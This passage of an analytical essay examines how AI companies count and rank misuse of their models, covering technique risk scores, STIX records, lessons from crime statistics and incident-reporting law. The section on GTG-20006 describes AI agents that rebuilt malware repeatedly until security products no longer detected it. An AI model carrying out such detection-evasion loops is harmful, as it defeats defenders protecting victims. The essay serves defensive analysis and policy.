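The risk scores can't show whether this is so. Malware developers make up two-thirds of the study, so their average score is probably fairly close to the overall 46.8. The average for lateral movement is about 1.2 times that, far below 10.4 times. But ARiES scores aren't proportional to harm. GTG-1002, the espionage actor with the maximum score of 100, probably did far more than twice the harm of an average account. Someone moving through a hospital's network could easily do more than ten times as much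 harm as someone whose malware never runs on a victim's computer. A company would need evidence of what happened to victims to estimate the ratio of harm, and it often won't have any.

The two defenses might also prevent different shares of the harm. A user who can't get malware from Claude may get it from another model or write it by hand. Someone asking for help with lateral movement may already be inside a network, so a block can come too late to prevent the break-in, though Anthropic may still be able to warn the victim. But Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users also used Claude to prepare their attacks, so blocking malware development could stop some of them before they reach a network.

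A company can use each ranking for a different kind of work. Automated filters can check every request, so they suit common behaviors, while human investigators suit rare and worrying ones. A small team could closely examine the 54 accounts, which come to about one a week over the year of the study, while 560 would be about 11 a week.

A short list of high-risk techniques would still miss many dangerous users. Remote services was one of five techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole study. But fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts (about 1.3%) used it, so no more than about 7% of the highest-risk accounts could have. Investigators who looked only for this technique would miss the rest.

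### What happens when malware rebuilds itself?

GTG-20006 is a good test of Bianco's claim that behavior is harder for attackers to change than other evidence. Its operators used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected their malware. When a product did, the agents found the parts that triggered detection, changed them and rebuilt the malware, repeating this until the products no longer detected it. The new version then went to a disposable server, ready for use. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove the process.

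Anthropic concluded that AI threatens defenders' ability to make attackers' work harder through "static detections alone", meaning rules that recognize malware by what its files contain. It added that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write and distribute them.

ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware analysis, has independent data on this actor's malware. In 25 days it received five versions of a component that installs other malware, and each had a different hash. Using fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, it found only two variants of the underlying code. An analyst could therefore count five pieces of malware, two variants or one actor. ReversingLabs says its data can't show whether AI produced the versions, and a human programmer could have made five in that time.

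These findings count against defenses that use exact hashes, but Bianco already considered hashes trivial to change. AI makes a bigger difference higher up the pyramid. Bianco placed signatures that can recognize modified versions of a file at the level of tools, because evading them used to require research, development and training. GTG-20006's agents did much of that work automatically. Replacing a tool therefore takes less work than it did, at least for attackers who can build a similar system.

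Some of the malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so a new signature wouldn't reach those computers no matter how quickly a vendor published it.

Signatures are still worth having because they stop attackers who don't rebuild their malware and let defenders search old records for break-ins they missed. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's report includes technical indicators that security teams can use. Many of those indicators will probably go out of date quickly.

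### Did the behavior last longer?

The actor's techniques changed much more slowly than its files. Microsoft (2026) tracks the actor behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks as Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Storm-2945 was targeting some victims with a form of phishing that gets people to approve an attacker's login on a genuine Microsoft page. Midnight Blizzard had been using the same technique since August 2024, and Microsoft didn't consider it fundamentally new.

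Defenders can block this technique without recognizing any malware. It relies on a sign-in method for devices that can't show a normal login page, and Microsoft recommends that organizations turn that method off wherever possible. Doing so protects an organization from this form of phishing however often the attackers rebuild their files.

But the same campaign shows that detection rules for behavior can fail too. One of the actor's scripts evaded a Microsoft rule that looks for suspicious behavior, and in its comments the author explained which detections they were trying to avoid. The underlying behavior was still stealing passwords and login sessions, but the script carried out one of the steps differently.

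The Center for Threat-Informed Defense distinguishes signs that appear only in some ways of carrying out a technique from signs that appear however an attacker does it. An AI agent that keeps rewriting a script can eventually avoid the first kind, especially if the attacker can test the script against the security product, but the attacker would have to give up the technique to avoid the second.

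AI may also be making it easier for attackers to switch techniques. Bianco assumed that attackers who lost a technique would have to spend a lot of time learning another. The median account in Anthropic's study used Claude for 16 techniques, and Guru and colleagues wrote that five years ago such a range might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. If attackers can get help with an unfamiliar technique whenever they need it, blocking their usual one will hinder them less than it did in 2013.

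GTG-20006 therefore weakens the case for signatures much more than the case for technique-based defenses. But it is only one actor, and its techniques may be unusually stable because it is state-backed and its aims rarely change. A criminal group that will attack anyone might abandon a blocked technique sooner.

### The case for putting actors first

A ranking of techniques treats everyone who uses a technique alike, but some users do far more damage than others. GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from one North African government body. If a few groups cause most of the harm, disrupting them is more useful than making a common technique slightly harder for everyone. But Anthropic selected the cases it reported, so they can't show what share of all harm comes from a few groups.

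Focusing on new techniques can also draw attention away from the most damaging groups. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026), a security blog post, describes smaller and newer extortion groups experimenting with AI agents that carry out attacks, but reports that affiliates of top ransomware operations such as Akira and Qilin were absent from this trend. A hospital that prepared only for attacks by AI agents might neglect the groups it has most reason to fear. The post gives one analyst's view, and an established group could be using AI in ways outsiders can't see.

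Actors also matter because criminals and professional security testers use many of the same techniques with different intent. A company that blocks these techniques for everyone makes its model less useful to defenders, but allowing them for everyone helps criminals. To treat the two groups differently, the company has to know something about who is asking.

### The case for putting techniques first

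Most targets can't do anything to an actor. A hotel chain that learns that Russian intelligence is interested in its guest Wi-Fi can't arrest or sanction anybody. But it can check its network settings for changes and secure the administrator accounts that control them.

The hotel's response would also be much the same if the attack had been attributed to the wrong group. CPO Magazine reported that the security firm ReliaQuest had described a similar campaign and linked it to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, while Microsoft blamed Midnight Blizzard, part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Both groups have redirected victims' internet traffic by tampering with DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers. According to Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026), APT28, which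 Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, has done this through home and small-office routers since at least August 2025. A defense against DNS tampering is useful against either group and against criminals who copy them.

Security products can't always tell actors apart either. One Microsoft alert for Storm-2945 indicates activity linked to a Russian state-sponsored actor, but Microsoft warns that unrelated attackers may trigger it. The customer should investigate in any case.

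How much weight a defender should give actors depends largely on what it can do about them. An AI company can ban an operator's accounts, watch for the operator's return and pass evidence to the police, so it has good reason to investigate actors. For most other organizations, an actor's name is useful mainly for identifying the techniques they are likely to face. A Ukrainian drone maker, for example, should give extra weight to GTG-20006's methods even if they are rare elsewhere. The Center's calculator produces a tailored top ten, but the inputs Microsoft lists for it cover an organization's systems, monitoring and security controls, not its likely attackers. The drone maker would have to adjust for its attackers itself.

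### What the companies changed

After the study of 832 accounts, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity, to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. It prioritized these techniques by risk rather than frequency. The real-time blocks on its most capable models also work by technique, since they apply no matter who sends the request. Its Cyber Verification Program considers the person as well as the technique.

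Guru and colleagues also describe work on detecting AI agents that link the stages of an attack by themselves. A defense that only matched requests to the catalog could miss such an agent, because each step might look ordinary.

Anthropic's responses to the cases in its September report mostly targeted actors. It banned the accounts it had linked to the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, took steps to detect the same people if they returned, and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. After banning the accounts behind GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage operation that included two undergraduates, it added monitoring to find related activity.

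Companies have also shared evidence about whole operations. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping it investigate the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Anthropic had seen how GTG-20006 used Claude to plan attacks and rebuild malware, while Microsoft had examined the malware and the redirected traffic.

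## How could a report give several counts without confusion?

A sign-up team, a prosecutor and a network defender each need a different count. A company can produce all of these counts from the same data if it keeps a separate record for each account, operator, organization and technique, and records how they are linked. In the invented example of 100 banned accounts, suppose investigators later decide that the ten independent malware writers are really the developer with 60 accounts. They change ten links, and the number of operators falls by ten while the number of accounts stays the same.

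### Linked records

Security companies already exchange information in a format that works this way, called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). It is a data standard from OASIS, an international standards body. A STIX file consists mainly of objects, each describing one thing, and relationships, each connecting two objects.

OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines a campaign as a set of malicious acts against particular targets over a period of time, usually with a clear objective. An intrusion set is a broader body of behavior and resources that analysts believe one organization directs, and it can include many campaigns over many years. The threat actor is whoever is responsible. Analysts can add new activity to an intrusion set without knowing the threat actor, much as Mandiant does with its UNC clusters. An attack pattern is a technique, and a sighting records that somebody saw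 a particular object and how often.

OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples* represents Mandiant's report on APT1 as one intrusion set with several campaigns and several threat actors. Both "one group" and "several actors" correctly describe APT1, and the STIX version shows which objects each description counts.

A threat actor in STIX can be a person, a group or an organization, so a count of threat actor objects alone would cause the same confusion as the term does in disruption reports. Analysts can avoid this by linking each threat actor to an identity object, which has a field for the type of entity, such as an individual or an organization.

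The table shows how one disrupted operation might look in STIX, using the phishing cluster that OpenAI described in October 2025 under the name "Phish and Scripts". OpenAI published the case as ordinary text, so the table is one reasonable way to convert it.

| STIX object | What it would record | Number |
|---|---|---|
| User account | Each ChatGPT account that OpenAI banned | Not published |
| Grouping | The cluster of accounts | 1 |
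| Campaign | Phishing and malware work aimed at Taiwan's chip industry, American academics and critics of the Chinese Communist Party | 1 |
| Intrusion set | UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, the groups that Proofpoint and Volexity track | 2 |
| Threat actor | An identified person or organization | 0 |
| Malware | GOVERSHELL, with HealthKick as an alias | 1 |
| Attack pattern | Phishing, malware development and other techniques | Depends on the catalog |
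| Sighting | Each technique that investigators saw in an account | Not published |

Someone who asks how many actors were involved could get the answer zero, one or two, but each answer now has a label.

The relationships also show how sure analysts are that two names refer to the same thing. In STIX, "duplicate-of" links two objects that describe the same thing, while "related-to" is a looser link. OpenAI reported only that its cluster overlapped with the two groups, so "related-to" is the right choice for now. If Proofpoint and Volexity concluded that they were tracking the same group, an analyst could add a "duplicate-of" link between the two intrusion sets, reducing the count of groups from two to one without deleting a record.

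STIX doesn't determine how finely analysts divide behavior. One OASIS example has an attack pattern for targeted phishing in general and another for how a particular adversary does it. An analyst who created a new attack pattern for every variation could make any actor look versatile. OASIS's *STIX Best Practices Guide Version 1.0.0* (2022) therefore recommends reusing the objects that MITRE publishes for ATT&CK.

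### What crime statistics learned

Police forces have faced the same problem for much longer. One incident can involve two offenders, three victims and four offenses, so someone has to decide whether to count incidents, offenders, victims or offenses.

The FBI has collected national crime figures since 1930. For most of that time it applied a hierarchy rule, under which police reported only the most serious offense in an incident. If a burglar also committed an aggravated assault, police reported only the assault. The newer National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) accepts up to ten offenses per incident and records details about victims and offenders, according to *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Analysts can count incidents, offenses or victims from the same data.

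*Effects of NIBRS2019* (2023) reports that the old rule left out 1,384 rapes and nearly 14,000 vehicle thefts when analysts converted the 2019 NIBRS data back to the old format.

The effect on overall crime rates was small. A study of 1,131 police agencies in 2000 found that the new method raised the reported crime rate by about 2%, and a later study of 2014 data found 2.1%. The effect can be much larger in a town with few crimes. If a town had two robberies in a year and one accompanied a murder, it would report one robbery under the old rule and two under the new one, an increase of 100%. The FBI (2015) told agencies that they could use its findings to explain such increases to the public. The Congressional Research Service also describes two ways to prevent misunderstanding: publishing raw counts next to percentages and showing several years of data under both methods.

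A hierarchy rule would distort figures on AI misuse far more. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of techniques in 832 banned accounts. Keeping only the most serious technique for each account would have discarded 94% of those observations. Classifying an operation under a single heading in a case study, such as "cyber" or "scam", has a similar effect, although the text can still describe the operation's other activities.

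Crime counts in England and Wales still omit some offenses, but the rules for omitting them are public. The basic rule in *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (Home Office, 2025) is one crime per victim. If a crime has no obvious victim, police count one for each offender or group of offenders. If a victim reports a sequence of crimes by the same offender all together, police record only one crime, of the most serious type. If the offender starts again after the police have been told, they record a new crime.

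These rules would give quite different totals for AI misuse. OpenAI treats the romance scam "Date Bait" as one operation, but counting each victim separately would probably add hundreds a month. "Stop News", the Russian influence operation that returned after OpenAI banned it, would count twice under the rule about offenders who start again, and readers would know why. An AI company could reasonably choose the opposite rule, as long as it published that rule.

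Crime statistics also have procedures for changes and mistakes. The Home Office (2013) keeps a public log of changes to its rules, with the latest entry from July 2026. Police who reclassify a crime must record their reasons in a form that an auditor can check. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime Recording Standard* says that police reclassify a recorded crime as "No Crime" if credible new information shows that none took place. The equivalent for an AI company would be to remove a wrongly banned customer from a published total.

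### Six disclosures

An AI company could apply most of these lessons by publishing six pieces of information with its figures. The table shows which of these "Phish and Scripts" includes.

| Disclosure | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of each figure | A "cluster" of ChatGPT accounts | The number of accounts and operators |
| Rule for linking accounts | Overlaps with two known groups, including an email address used to register an account | The evidence that connected the accounts to each other, and how much OpenAI required |
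| How the company selected the case | The report contains "examples" of disruptions | How many similar cases OpenAI left out, and why it chose this one |
| Denominator | Nothing | The number of active accounts and the period |
| Catalog and version | Categories from the "LLM ATT&CK Framework" | The version |
| Corrections to earlier totals | A new total of over 40 networks | How it relates to the 2024 total of more than 20 operations |

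The gaps matter only to someone who wants to add this case to others or compare it with them.

The unit can be unclear even when a company gives a number. OpenAI estimated in the same report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. It didn't say whether it was comparing people, accounts or conversations. If it meant conversations, and a typical scammer has 50 while a typical worried user has one, a ratio of 3 to 1 for conversations would be 150 to 1 for people.

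The catalog matters because the "LLM ATT&CK Framework" is a different list from MITRE ATT&CK, despite the name. Its categories cover AI-assisted attacks, and some are very broad. In another case in the report, OpenAI put stealing browser passwords, monitoring the clipboard and sending out stolen data in one category. MITRE lists these separately, so a count of OpenAI's categories can't be compared with Anthropic's 482 catalog entries.

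A complete disclosure needn't be long. The invented company could write:

> In June we banned 100 accounts for malicious use, out of one million active accounts. This count includes every such ban. We linked the accounts to 36 operators, requiring two independent kinds of evidence for each link. We matched their activity to version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK and counted techniques but not sub-techniques. We have reduced our operator total for May from 34 to 31 because we found three duplicates.

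This would prevent most errors that come from mixing units, but it wouldn't show how many malicious accounts the company missed, which would take a random sample.

### The same actor in two companies' totals

Even companies that made all six disclosures couldn't simply add up their totals, because they might count the same actor more than once. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. The operators of "Stop News" used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. The "Phish and Scripts" users asked ChatGPT about automating more of their work with DeepSeek, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that they went ahead.

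Suppose one company reports 40 operators, another reports 30, and 12 operators appear in both totals. The two companies have then reported 58 different operators (40 + 30 − 12). A reader who doesn't know the overlap can conclude only that the number is between 40 and 70.

The overlap could also be used to estimate how many operators neither company caught. The second company found 12 of the first company's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the operators who use both models, then its 30 operators imply a total of about 100, of whom 42 are still undetected. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and checking how many appear in a later catch. The method assumes that every operator uses both models and that each company's detection is independent of the other's. Both assumptions are probably false. Many operators use only one model, which makes the estimate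 too high, and companies alert each other, which makes it too low, so the estimate would be rough at best.

To avoid double counting, when one crime affects several police forces' areas in England and Wales, the force that first became aware of it records it. AI companies could adopt the same rule and mark an operation as "already reported" in later publications. OpenAI did something close to this when it linked an operation in Anthropic's reporting to the actor behind "A2Z".

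To apply the rule, companies have to recognize when they are looking at the same actor. STIX helps with the easiest cases. OASIS recommends calculating the identifier for a technical detail, such as an internet address, from the detail itself, so two companies that record the same address get the same identifier without consulting each other. This doesn't help when someone uses temporary email addresses, as the "ScopeCreep" developer did. A match on a shared VPN address can also be misleading.

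Companies do exchange some of this information. OpenAI shared technical indicators with industry partners in its Russian and Korean malware cases, and Anthropic shares findings with governments and threat intelligence partners when it considers them relevant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can use it to compare what they know about an actor, but as the Forum described it, the agreement is for warning one another and doesn't commit them to a common list of actors or a combined public total.

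### What the law counts

Two sets of rules require some AI companies to report incidents, but both define an incident mainly by what happened rather than by who did it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to report "serious incidents" to regulators within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, including when they result from malicious use. For example, a company would have to report an attack in which someone used its model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, but it generally wouldn't have to report an attacker it banned before any harm occurred.

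California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a much higher bar for most misuse. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have played a particular role, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must also report when stolen model weights (the files that make up a model) or loss of control of a model leads to death or injury, and when a model deceives its developer. Nearly all the cases in disruption reports would fall outside these definitions, probably including the espionage campaign by GTG-1002, since nothing Anthropic published suggests harm on the scale of a catastrophic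 risk.

A total of reported incidents will therefore be a poor measure of malicious use. One operator could cause several incidents, a hundred operators could cause none, and some incidents will involve no malicious user. Neither text has a detailed counting rule like the Home Office's, so attacks on five hospitals in one week could count as one incident or five. STIX 2.1 doesn't resolve this, because its incident object has little more than a name and a description unless the user adds an extension.

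The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering ordinary misuse, since Anthropic's report under that law includes measures against accounts. European regulators may therefore receive one figure based on accounts and another based on serious harm, without an explanation of how the two relate.

### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Detailed records can be expensive. Anderson, South Carolina, a town with about 27,000 residents and 100 police officers, was quoted $130,000 to $200,000 to set up NIBRS. The FBI planned to accept only NIBRS data from January 2021, but so many agencies weren't ready that it went back to accepting both formats. In 2023, 73% of agencies used NIBRS, 12% used the old format and 15% reported nothing. A demanding standard can leave gaps that make national totals less reliable.

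Large AI companies have more resources than a small police department, but they also have far more to record. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes per account, investigating all of them would take about 950 years of full-time work. A sensible compromise would be to keep full linked records for the cases that investigators study anyway and to publish only account totals for the rest. The six disclosures take much less work because the company already knows most of the answers.

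Linked records are also a greater risk to privacy than separate ones. A file that connects a person's accounts, location, employer and conversations would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government. Some of the people in it would be innocent, such as customers whose keys had been stolen. The public needs only the counts, which an outside auditor could check under a confidentiality agreement. Sharing records between companies is harder to make safe. Replacing email addresses with identifiers calculated from them hides less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of addresses can calculate the same identifiers and look for matches.

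Attackers would read the disclosures too. If a company revealed that it links accounts by payment card, more careful attackers would use a different card for each account. The company can avoid this by stating how much evidence it requires to link accounts, such as two independent kinds, without naming the kinds. OASIS similarly recommends keeping a full version of incident records for internal use and a filtered copy for sharing. Publishing totals reveals less, since operators can already tell which of their accounts still work.

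False precision is harder to avoid, because "36 operators" looks as exact as "100 accounts". STIX lets analysts attach a confidence score to each object and link, but a score of 80 is only as reliable as the judgment behind it, and two companies may use the same number differently. OASIS advises groups that share data to agree on one scale. In a public report, a range would be easier to understand. If the invented company had inconclusive evidence that the ten independent malware writers were all the developer, it could report 100 accounts and 26 to 36 operators.
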